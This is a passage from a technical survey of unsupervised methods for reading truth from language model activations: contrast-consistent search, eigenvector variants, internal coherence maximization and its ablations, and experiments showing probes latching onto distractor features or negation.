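The eigenproblem matches CCS where CCS is stable, including at the period, where PCA had collapsed on comparisons and cities. Where CCS accuracy varies with the random start, the eigenproblem falls somewhere in the middle of the CCS range, and on SNLI (which asks whether one sentence follows from another) it does worse than a typical CCS run. Its advantage is reliability, since it avoids the unlucky starts that can leave CCS at 48% on EntailmentBank.

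The eigenvalues also show whether the pairs isolate a single contrast. For Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest. The eigenvalues are closer together for the datasets on which CCS is erratic. Two stand out for COPA, where the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem examined the COPA examples at the extremes of the top direction and found that it tracked sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious" by how pleasant they are. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS run. The second component of ordinary PCA did equally well, at 71%, so the advantage of the eigenproblem here is that it shows there are two candidate directions, though choosing between them required labels.

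### Truth and polarity together

The same method can search for several features at once. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city, varying the country and whether the statement included "not".

| Statement | Is it true? | Is it true without "not"? | Does it contain "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is in Italy | no | no | no |
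| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in Italy | yes | no | yes |

They form C by adding up all four versions and D by stacking the six differences between them. Four versions can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, and the first three eigenvectors matched the three columns of the table. The first separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third separated them by polarity (whether "not" was present). This agrees with a 2024 finding by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that truth and polarity share a small subspace of the activations.

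Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, instead use polarity to test whether a CCS probe classifies a statement and its opposite consistently. Each pair contains a harmful statement and a safe one, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles" and "Women excel in leadership roles". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement makes four texts per pair. They train the probe with the ordinary CCS loss and use the relation between the harmful and safe statements only in two metrics.

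The probe's outputs are a for the safe statement with "Yes", b for the safe statement with "No", c for the harmful statement with "Yes" and d for the harmful statement with "No".

- Polar consistency is ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²] × sign(a − c) × sign(d − b). Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so the ideal value is near zero. A negative value means that the "Yes" texts favor one statement and the "No" texts the other.
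- The contradiction index is ac + bd. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

The first three rows below are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues. The last row gives the formulas' values for a probe that has learned nothing.

| a | b | c | d | Polar consistency | Contradiction index | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 | favors the safe statement |
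| 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 | favors the harmful statement |
| 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 | contradicts itself |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no information |

They applied the metrics to every layer of 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. One dataset had 622 pairs that mixed negations with freely reworded opposites, and another had 625 pairs built by negation. A control version of the second replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, results on the two main datasets differed by only 0.03 in polar consistency and 0.07 in the contradiction index, while replacing "not" with "ttt" changed these metrics by 0.27 and 0.32. The larger models also separated harmful from safe statements better, reaching at least 75% accuracy in 28% of their layers, compared with 1.6% for the smaller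 models. Versions tuned to follow instructions or detect harmful text had lower contradiction scores than their base models.

The control shows that the probes respond to the word "not" and not just to an extra token, but it is weaker evidence about what the models take to be true. Among layers of the larger models that reached 75% accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of a probe with no information. Many of the pairs also aren't strict negations. Both example statements would be false if women were average leaders. A probe could also separate harmful from safe statements by their hostile tone, regardless of whether they are true.

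### Why conjunctions break the symmetry

All these methods rely on negation, which can't determine which end of a direction corresponds to true. If A is true and its negation B is false, flipping both truth values still leaves one true and the other false.

| Claim | Correct | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A | true | false |
| not A | false | true |
| B | false | true |
| not B | true | false |
| A and B | false | true |

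Both columns satisfy every negation constraint, but the flipped column makes "A and B" true while A is false, which breaks the rule for conjunctions.

Burns and colleagues proposed using conjunctions and disjunctions to tell which of a probe's two groups contains the true claims. If A and B come from different groups, "A and B" belongs in the false group and "A or B" belongs in the true one.

A conjunction breaks the symmetry between true and false only when the two claims it joins differ in truth value. If A and B are both true, so is "A and B", and flipping makes all three false, which is consistent. Entailment can also break the symmetry, but only for some assignments. For example, a cat is an animal but not a dog, and flipping those two values would make it a dog but not an animal, which is impossible because every dog is an animal.

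A flipped conjunction follows the rule for "or", since it is true whenever at least one of its flipped parts is true. The procedure therefore works only if the model's activations reflect the difference between "and" and "or", and if a probe fitted to simple claims also works on compound ones. Even a probe that puts each conjunction in the right group only 70% of the time is accurate enough if its errors are independent, because a majority vote over 100 conjunctions would then be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries. But if the probe is systematically backward on compound sentences, using more conjunctions would only make the wrong answer more certain.

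### Do truth directions carry over to compound claims?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this with probes fitted to labeled statements, without using logical relations in the fitting. The statements covered six topics, including the locations of cities, classes of animals and symbols of chemical elements. For negation, they fitted four kinds of probe to affirmative statements such as "The salmon is a fish" and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5, which is chance level.

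| Model | Topics with AUC above 0.5 on negated statements, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

They fitted the probes to all the single-claim statements and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe scored above 0.5 on both. Disjunctions were clearly harder than conjunctions on three topics, which suggests that "and" is a better choice than "or" when using the procedure of Burns and colleagues.

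As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted probes to statements about animals. The AUC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the original probes relied on something the model had learned in pretraining. Still, an AUC just above 0.5 is easy to beat, and the statements used for fitting covered the same facts as the compound ones. The results show that some of the signal carries over to "and" and "or", but they don't show that a probe could classify compound claims about facts it wasn't fitted on.

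Bao and colleagues attribute the failures on negation to weaker models representing truth less consistently. The layer they read may also explain some of the failures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes fitted to statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On the negations of these statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. The probes in the middle layers also worked well on negations.

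As the four statements about Paris show, a probe fitted only to statements without "not" can learn either whether a statement is true or whether it would be true with any "not" removed, because the two are the same for those statements. If it learns the second, it classifies those statements perfectly but gets every negated statement backward. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction for this second property dominates in the early layers and fades later. At layer 12, it and the direction for truth itself each explained about a third of the variance related to truth. Bao and colleagues read the base version of the 8B model at layer 12 and the instruct version at layer 13, close to where the two directions are about equally strong, so their mixed results for these models may reflect the choice of layer as much as the models' ability.

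Fitting a probe to both affirmative and negated statements removes the ambiguity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this in 2023 with statements about cities, then tested the probes on negated statements about Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with a classifier given only the wording of the statements. The classifier was right 50% of the time, while the probes were right 96% of the time on Llama-2-13B and 99% on Llama-2-70B, so wording alone can't explain the transfer.

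Poulis and colleagues also found limits with relations other than negation. Truth was easy to read from the early and middle layers for conjunctions of two facts about cities. It emerged in later layers, and less clearly, for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe can read the truth of a compound claim from a layer only if the model has computed it by then.

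### Imposing a probability rule on embeddings

The counterpart of negation for probabilities is the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to one. A forecaster who breaks this rule can be led to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Language models often break it when asked about an event and its complement separately. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) used the rule to train a network without showing it any true probabilities.

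They asked Gemma-2-9b-instruct 1,728 questions about dice, such as the chance of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, along with the complement of each. From each question they took the embedding, which here means the final-layer activations at the last token. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each embedding and a decoder rebuilds it. The encoder reduced each embedding to ten numbers. Training alternated between two tasks:

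1. Rebuild the embedding of a question from its ten numbers, while keeping those numbers close to a bell curve centered on zero.
2. Flip the sign of the first number, leave the other nine alone, and produce the embedding of the complementary question.

To do well at the second task, the networks have to store whatever distinguishes an event from its complement in the first number, z. Zhu and colleagues interpret z as log odds, up to a scale factor. If that factor is 1, the probability is eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), and changing the sign of z turns a probability p into 1 − p. An event with a z of 1.1 gets a probability of 0.75, and its complement, with a z of −1.1, gets 0.25. In practice the two probabilities don't add up to exactly 1, because the encoder processes each question separately and the two values of z may not be exact opposites.

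The table gives results for 480 dice questions that were not in the training set. Incoherence is the average distance between the sum of the two probabilities and one, and the error is the mean squared difference from the true probability.

| Method | Incoherence | Correlation with true probabilities | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated probabilities, rescaled to add up to one | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
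| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flip task | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The sign-flip task made the recovered probabilities more coherent than the stated ones, but not more accurate. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by their sum achieved as much coherence without any training. Asking the model both questions in one prompt and letting it reason first worked better still, with almost no incoherence, a correlation of 0.81 and an error of 0.07. On Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, the method reduced incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07 on the training questions, but the error rose from 0.097 to 0.113. These results give little support to the idea that the embeddings contain better probabilities than the model states, at least for dice. The method's main advantage is that it generalized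 to new dice, which the linear probe did not, even though the probe was trained on the true probabilities.

The experiment also shows the flip. Nothing in the training determines whether a positive z means that an event is likely or unlikely. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure on earlier layers of Gemma, using the training questions, the correlation between the recovered and true probabilities was 0.77 at layer 29, −0.76 at layer 25 and −0.79 at layer 19. Incoherence stayed between 0.02 and 0.04 at all three layers, so the flip was not visible in the coherence score.

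Zhu and colleagues suggest adding a rule for conjunctions, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which could detect the reversal, but they have not tried it. For two fair coin flips, the probabilities of heads on the first, heads on the second and heads on both are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Replacing each with its complement gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, which breaks the rule because heads on both flips can't be more likely than heads on the first.

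## Searching for a set of labels that agree with one another

Jiaxin Wen, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM searches for a set of labels, whereas contrast-consistent search and its relatives search for a direction in a model's activations. Given a set of unlabeled claims, ICM looks for true-or-false labels such that the model can predict each label from the others, and it uses a few logical rules to exclude trivial solutions. Researchers can then use the labeled claims as examples in a prompt or as training data.

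ICM is less likely than CCS to confuse the true group with the false one, because its labels are the words "True" and "False", and the model learned how people use those words in pretraining.

### Scoring a set of labels

The score has two parts. The first, mutual predictability, measures how well the labels predict one another. For each claim xᵢ with label yᵢ, the researchers fill a prompt with all the other claims and their labels, add xᵢ at the end, and read off the probability that the pretrained model gives to yᵢ. They add up the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole dataset D:

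P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled claims)

This sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can learn from examples. Marking correct calculations true and incorrect ones false is one such pattern. Marking every claim true is another, because after a hundred claims marked true, the model will predict the same label for the next one.

The second part counts contradictions. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the labels on claims i and j conflict and 0 if they don't:

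I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so each conflict counts twice. The full score is

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability. The researchers start with α = 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

The search uses very little logic. Two solutions to a math problem cannot both be true if their final answers differ, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Read literally, these rules forbid marking every claim true but allow marking every claim false.

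### The search

A dataset of 2,560 claims has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible truth assignments, too many to score them all. ICM builds a good one step by step, using a procedure modeled on simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some changes that worsen the score early on and fewer as it proceeds.

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and repair any conflicts.
2. Pick another claim, which may be new or already labeled. New claims that are logically related to labeled ones get a higher chance, for example 100 times as high.
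3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable after reading the labeled claims.
4. If the label conflicts with another, try every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and take the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the changes if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep them with probability exp(Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and declines.

At the first step, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5. After 2,560 steps, T has fallen to about 1.1 and that chance is about 1%.

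Suppose the labeled set contains "8 + 5 = 13" and "17 + 25 = 32", both marked true. The second label was assigned at random and is wrong. The search then picks "17 + 25 = 42", and the model gives "true" a higher probability than "false", which creates a conflict because 17 + 25 can't have two different answers. The table shows the four ways to label the two answers to 17 + 25, with "8 + 5 = 13" still marked true. The probabilities are invented. Each product multiplies the probabilities of the three labels, where each label's probability is calculated given the other two.

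| 17 + 25 = 42 | 17 + 25 = 32 | Product | αP | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.162 | −91.0 | 2 | −93.0 |
| true | false | 0.504 | −34.3 | 0 | −34.3 |
| false | true | 0.112 | −109.5 | 0 | −109.5 |
| false | false | 0.072 | −131.6 | 0 | −131.6 |

The repair step compares the three consistent rows and chooses the second, which corrects the earlier mistake. If the two original labels had a product of 0.28, U was −63.6 before the search added the new claim, so U has risen and the search keeps the change. Because the repair comes before the decision to accept or reject, the search can keep a correct label even if it contradicts a wrong one assigned earlier.

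In this example, U depends almost entirely on predictability. With α at 50, the penalty of 2 for a conflict lowers U by as much as a 4% drop in the product of the probabilities. The researchers found that maximizing U without repairs still left many contradictions, so the search actively looks for consistent alternatives.

### Results

The main experiments covered four tasks: judging whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct (GSM8K), judging answers to questions from TruthfulQA, picking the better of two replies (Alpaca), and deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models that had received no further training, the 8B model for GSM8K and the 70B model for the other tasks. The table gives test accuracy in percent for a model asked directly and for models given labels from three sources.

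| Task | Asked directly | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Labels supplied with the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author gender | 65 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

On three tasks, ICM came within about one point of the supplied labels and beat CCS by between 10 and 28 points. On Alpaca, it beat the supplied labels. Each of Alpaca's training labels comes from one person, while the researchers scored the test against the majority vote of four people, so ICM's labels were less noisy than a single rater's, though they were still predictions of what people prefer.

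The researchers chose the gender task because models are much better at it than people, which is the kind of case that motivates work without human labels. Five annotators averaged 60% on 100 test pairs, compared with about 80% for ICM.

Another task was designed to be impossible. The researchers generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem is better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with quality, so its predictions don't favor that labeling over others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues write in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary on Anthropic's blog, that ICM cannot elicit skills that aren't salient to the pretrained model. The other limitation they name is that ICM doesn't work with long inputs, because many labeled examples have to fit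 into one prompt.

To get around the length limit, the researchers built a variant that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. It divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. Within each group of logically related claims, it keeps the label with the highest confidence and changes the others to agree with it.

They used ICM to train reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during reinforcement learning. In the first version of the paper, a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku and trained without human labels scored 75.0% on the standard RewardBench test, while one trained on Anthropic's human labels scored 72.2%. An assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised model. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer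 on more data, won 92% of comparisons against the same opponent.

In a later version with Claude 4 Sonnet, the unsupervised reward model scored 0.79 after training on 5,000 unlabeled comparisons, 6% better than one trained on 512 human labels. But a supervised model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. It reached 0.66 on two hard parts of the test, where most of the other reward models stayed close to guessing. Unlike human labels, ICM can't teach a model anything beyond what it can already do.

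### What simpler methods achieve

The researchers at first called their findings "clearly too good to be true". They reran the search on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the results with separate code. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* how much of the performance requires ICM.

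They measured how much of the gap each method closes between a model asked directly and a model given true labels. If the first is right 50% of the time and the second 70%, a method that reaches 65% closes three quarters of the gap. They began with a very weak method, which puts two randomly labeled examples in the prompt. It closed between 53% and 93% of the gap on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

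Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so the examples must help in some other way. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the examples show the model the task and the form the answer should take. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its score with true labels in the prompt. On GSM8K, the model reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with true ones, so the content of the labels mattered there.

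To close the remaining gap, they used bootstrapped few-shot labeling. The model first labels some claims with no examples. Eight of these predictions, half true and half false, then serve as examples in the prompts for a new batch, and the predictions for that batch provide the examples for the next round. Two rounds were enough, since more added only one or two points.

They combined bootstrapping with enforced consistency. For each math problem, they marked the solution with the highest truth score and any others that gave the same answer true, and marked the rest false. If no solution had a positive score, they marked all the solutions false. For each pair of replies in Alpaca, they marked the higher-scoring of the two opposite claims true and the other false.

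| Source of labels | Gap recovered, examples in a prompt | Gap recovered, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels (for fine-tuning, predictions made with them) | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

None of these methods computes mutual predictability, which the ICM researchers consider the most important term in their score. Bootstrapping may increase it anyway, because the model chooses each new label after reading the earlier ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* makes a related theoretical argument that bootstrapping approximates a one-directional form of the objective that ICM maximizes. So the ablation shows that a search designed to maximize agreement among labels adds little on these datasets, but not that agreement is useless.

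The search also takes a lot of compute. The ICM researchers report that it takes two to four iterations per label, but each iteration scores every claim labeled so far, so the total compute grows with the square of the number of claims. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that labeling n claims takes at least n²/2 runs of the model, which is about 33,000 runs for 256 claims and 3.3 million for 2,560. Labeling 256 claims with the 70B model took them hours on four H200 graphics processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their experiments for this reason, noting that its labels are about as accurate.

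Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the search. With the official code and the original settings, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and declined to 60%. Knowing when to stop the search would require true labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Two groups have since reported good results with ICM on other data, so the search can work, but a single run may not be reliable.

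Some of ICM's apparent gains come from a weak baseline. The original prompts ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict numbers rather than words. On author gender, where the prompt format also differed, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% by asking the model directly, ten points more than the original paper reported. They got about 78% with true labels in the prompt. The model still far outperforms people at this task, with little need for ICM.

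The near-tie with true labels also depends on the size of the dataset. When they increased the training data from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, accuracy from fine-tuning on true labels rose by around ten points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. They did not run ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a small training run mainly brings out what a model can already do, while a large one also teaches it new things, and a model can learn little that is new from labels it produced itself.

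### What the logical rules contribute

Removing the logical part of ICM's score made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search without it almost always gave every claim the same label. The ICM paper concludes that logic mainly prevents such uniform labelings, which makes the results less variable, and that mutual predictability accounts for the successes.

The ablation points to a larger role for logical consistency. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the model's direct answers, corrected only for consistency, nearly matched fine-tuning on true labels. This method used no search and no examples in the prompt. In a comment on the LessWrong post about *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the ablation project's mentor described being excited about mutual predictability at first but becoming "more skeptical" that it is essential. Another commenter, who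 was replicating the work, found that consistency was a much larger factor.

This simple rule may help so much because it corrects for a model's bias toward calling claims true. Suppose a model gives "A is better than B" a score of 2.0 and "B is better than A" a score of 1.5, where anything above zero counts as true. Judged separately, both claims come out true, and a model that does this for every pair will be right half the time. The rule accepts only the claim with the higher score. Comparing the scores removes the bias, which helps if true claims still tend to score higher. The constant b drops out of the verdict in CCS in the same way. On this reading, the rule makes better use of a preference the model already has, whether or not that preference is right, and adds no knowledge about which reply is better.

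On TruthfulQA, the rule did contain information about the true labels. In their summary, Wen and colleagues describe it as forbidding two different answers to the same question from both being correct. That would be wrong for many questions, because several differently worded answers can be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule the researchers actually used required answers with the same true label to get the same predicted label, and answers with opposite true labels to get opposite ones. For a question with six candidate answers, this leaves only two of the 64 possible labelings.

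One example question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same true label, so the rule requires the model to accept all four or reject all four. If the model is sure that one is wrong, it also gets the other three right. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't cleanly show how well a method without labels performs. Even with this help, correcting the model's direct answers for consistency did not match true labels on TruthfulQA, though bootstrapping closed most of the gap.

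Enforcing a rule also requires related claims. A training set can include several solutions to each problem, but a user may ask about just one. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore applied the rules to the training data and tested the resulting models on single claims, so the improvement had to carry over to answers the rules had not corrected.

### Labels for moral judgments and group values

Two studies from 2026 applied ICM to questions of value, where people disagree and good labels are hard to get. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei had four pretrained models label moral judgments such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday judgments, each model's ICM labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time. On ETHICS, a set of short moral scenarios, the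 gains depended on the kind of question.

| Model and type of question | Asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense morality | 65 | 86 |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense morality | 67 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, utilitarian comparisons | 52 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B, utilitarian comparisons | 49 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, utilitarian comparisons | 76 | 82 |

The utilitarian questions ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. Accuracy on all these items measures agreement with the people who labeled them, who for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The results are good evidence that pretrained models can predict such judgments, but they don't show whether the judgments are right.

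Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that a particular group has or should have a particular human right. ICM reduced the error rate from 12.0% for the pretrained models to 4.1%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the test counts a failure to affirm a right as an error, so marking every statement true would earn a perfect score. ICM's best-known failure is giving every example the same label.

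Political opinions show the risk more directly. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) applied bootstrapped labeling to a mixture of math solutions and political claims with no factual answer. The method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ask what a particular group thinks, which avoids the question of whose values are right. Whether most people in Turkey agreed with a survey statement is a matter of fact, and a model may have learned the answer from its training text. They used ICM to label survey questions for each of 13 countries and three US political affiliations, then gave the labels to a chat model as examples and asked it new questions about the same group. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy using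 ICM's labels was 71.7% on the countries and 81.9% on the political groups, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% using the true survey results.

They also tested whether agreement among the labels matters apart from accuracy. They scrambled ICM's labels so that the same number were correct but they no longer fit together well, and accuracy on new questions dropped by about eight points on both surveys. The ICM researchers had found the same effect on their own datasets. A likely reason is that a model infers a pattern from its examples, and scattered errors make the pattern harder to find than coherent errors do. If so, a coherent set of labels would teach whatever it expresses more effectively, even if that is a mistaken view.

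For Nigeria and Russia, the method was not significantly better than asking the chat model directly, and for Brazil it was worse. For the three countries with the lowest accuracy under ICM, Mahbub and colleagues added the true answer to the question on which ICM was least certain, kept that label fixed, and repeated the search. They did this once in each of four splits of the data. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when they added the same number of true answers to randomly chosen questions. They attribute the initial failures to sparse training text about some populations, but Britain was also among the three, and English-language text about Britain is plentiful. In all three countries, the corrected labels were more accurate but had a lower coherence score than the labels ICM produced unaided.

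## When the most consistent feature is not truth

As those survey labels showed, the more coherent of two sets of labels can be the less accurate one. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no feature of a question, even an irrelevant one, can get a perfect score under its loss.

### The proof and what it leaves open

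Choose any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Now imagine a probe that gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Both terms of the loss are zero:

- Consistency: (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
- Confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is zero.

The probe's verdict is then h as well, so it answers yes whenever a question mentions an animal.

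| Question | Mentions an animal (h) | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Is Paris in France? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Is Paris in Italy? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |

This probe is right half the time, but its loss is as low as that of a probe that is always right. A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such features, all with the same loss.

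Real probes never reach a loss of exactly zero, because the sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. A second theorem covers these probes when the loss uses the symmetric confidence term. For any probe and any set of verdicts, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives those verdicts. Replacing both probabilities for a question with one minus their value changes its verdict. If a probe gives a pair 0.9 and 0.2, the new values are 0.1 and 0.8. Both terms of the loss are 0.01 before and after, but the verdict changes from 0.85 to 0.15. Swapping true and false for every question at once also preserves the loss, but one labeled question is enough to undo that. Because the theorem allows a swap on each question separately, a label for one question gives no information about whether the verdicts on the others are correct.

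The proof concerns only the loss, and Farquhar and colleagues note that it doesn't show that a linear probe can express a given h, or that training would find it. Requiring the probe to be linear is a weak restriction on the training questions, since a linear probe that reads thousands of activations can usually fit an arbitrary pattern on a few hundred texts. On new questions, the requirement rules out nearly every h and leaves the features that the model itself computes and represents along some direction. Burns and colleagues could still be right that few of those features obey the logic of truth, but the proof means that the case for CCS has to rest on what models represent, which only experiments can show.

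Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already made the related argument that a probe could satisfy the rule for complements without having found truth. The probability that a claim is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always one, and the same holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann add that the remaining axioms of probability would exclude some properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

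The example of being both true and commonly believed works less well for contrast pairs. If most people reject a true claim, neither the claim nor its negation has this property. A probe for it would give both a low probability, and CCS would penalize the probe for that. The other example, "believed by most people", avoids this problem because people who believe a claim generally reject its negation.

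### Inserted words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS, PCA and k-means find features other than truth. They fitted each method from 50 random starts. In the first experiment, they gave Chinchilla pairs of prompts containing the same movie review, one stating that the sentiment was "positive" and the other that it was "negative". They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half.

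Without the added words, all three methods identified the sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the level of chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes identified that word with 100% accuracy. T5 gave similar results on the reviews. A version of T5 tuned to follow instructions was less affected, though some CCS probes still learned the word.

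*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains why an added word doesn't cancel out even though both halves of a pair end in it. A model can represent combinations of features, so the answer may affect an activation more strongly before one word than before the other. In this made-up example, the average is 2 for the "positive" texts and −2 for the "negative" ones.

| End of the text | Activation | After subtracting the average |
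|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 3 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −3 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | 1 |

The halves of each pair now have opposite values, and the "Banana" pairs point the opposite way from the "Shed" pairs. Truth produced the same pattern in the example about cats, so neither CCS nor PCA can use the pattern to distinguish the two features, and both methods find whichever feature varies more.

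The second experiment used a more realistic distraction than random words at the end of the text. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment, and the CCS results no longer split depending on the random starting point. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5, while about five were needed for the instruction-tuned T5.

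Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may track Alice's opinion, or may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the answer at the end of the text. Either feature would mislead someone using the probe to find truth, but only the first would show that a probe can detect a simulated person's beliefs.

A third experiment removed that ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and explained that she is an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. A user who checked such a probe only on films and animals would think it worked. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer here, and the instruction-tuned T5 was accurate throughout.

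*Cluster-norm* later repeated the experiments on other models and found weaker effects. It could not reproduce the result about companies on any of three models. With Alice's opinion stated, the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B fell to 56%, but only a few of the probes predicted her opinion. On the other models tested, her opinion was often a distraction, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The general problem therefore seems real, but its size depends heavily on the model.

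### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann looked for failures that occur without a planted distraction. They used LLaMA 30b, a Meta model from 2023, and began with a type of labeled probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had introduced that year. They fitted the probes to affirmative statements on several topics, then tested them on a topic left out of the fitting, such as science, and on negations like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For the last column, they added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the fitting data.

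| Layer, counted from the end | Science statements | Negated science statements | Negated, after adding data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
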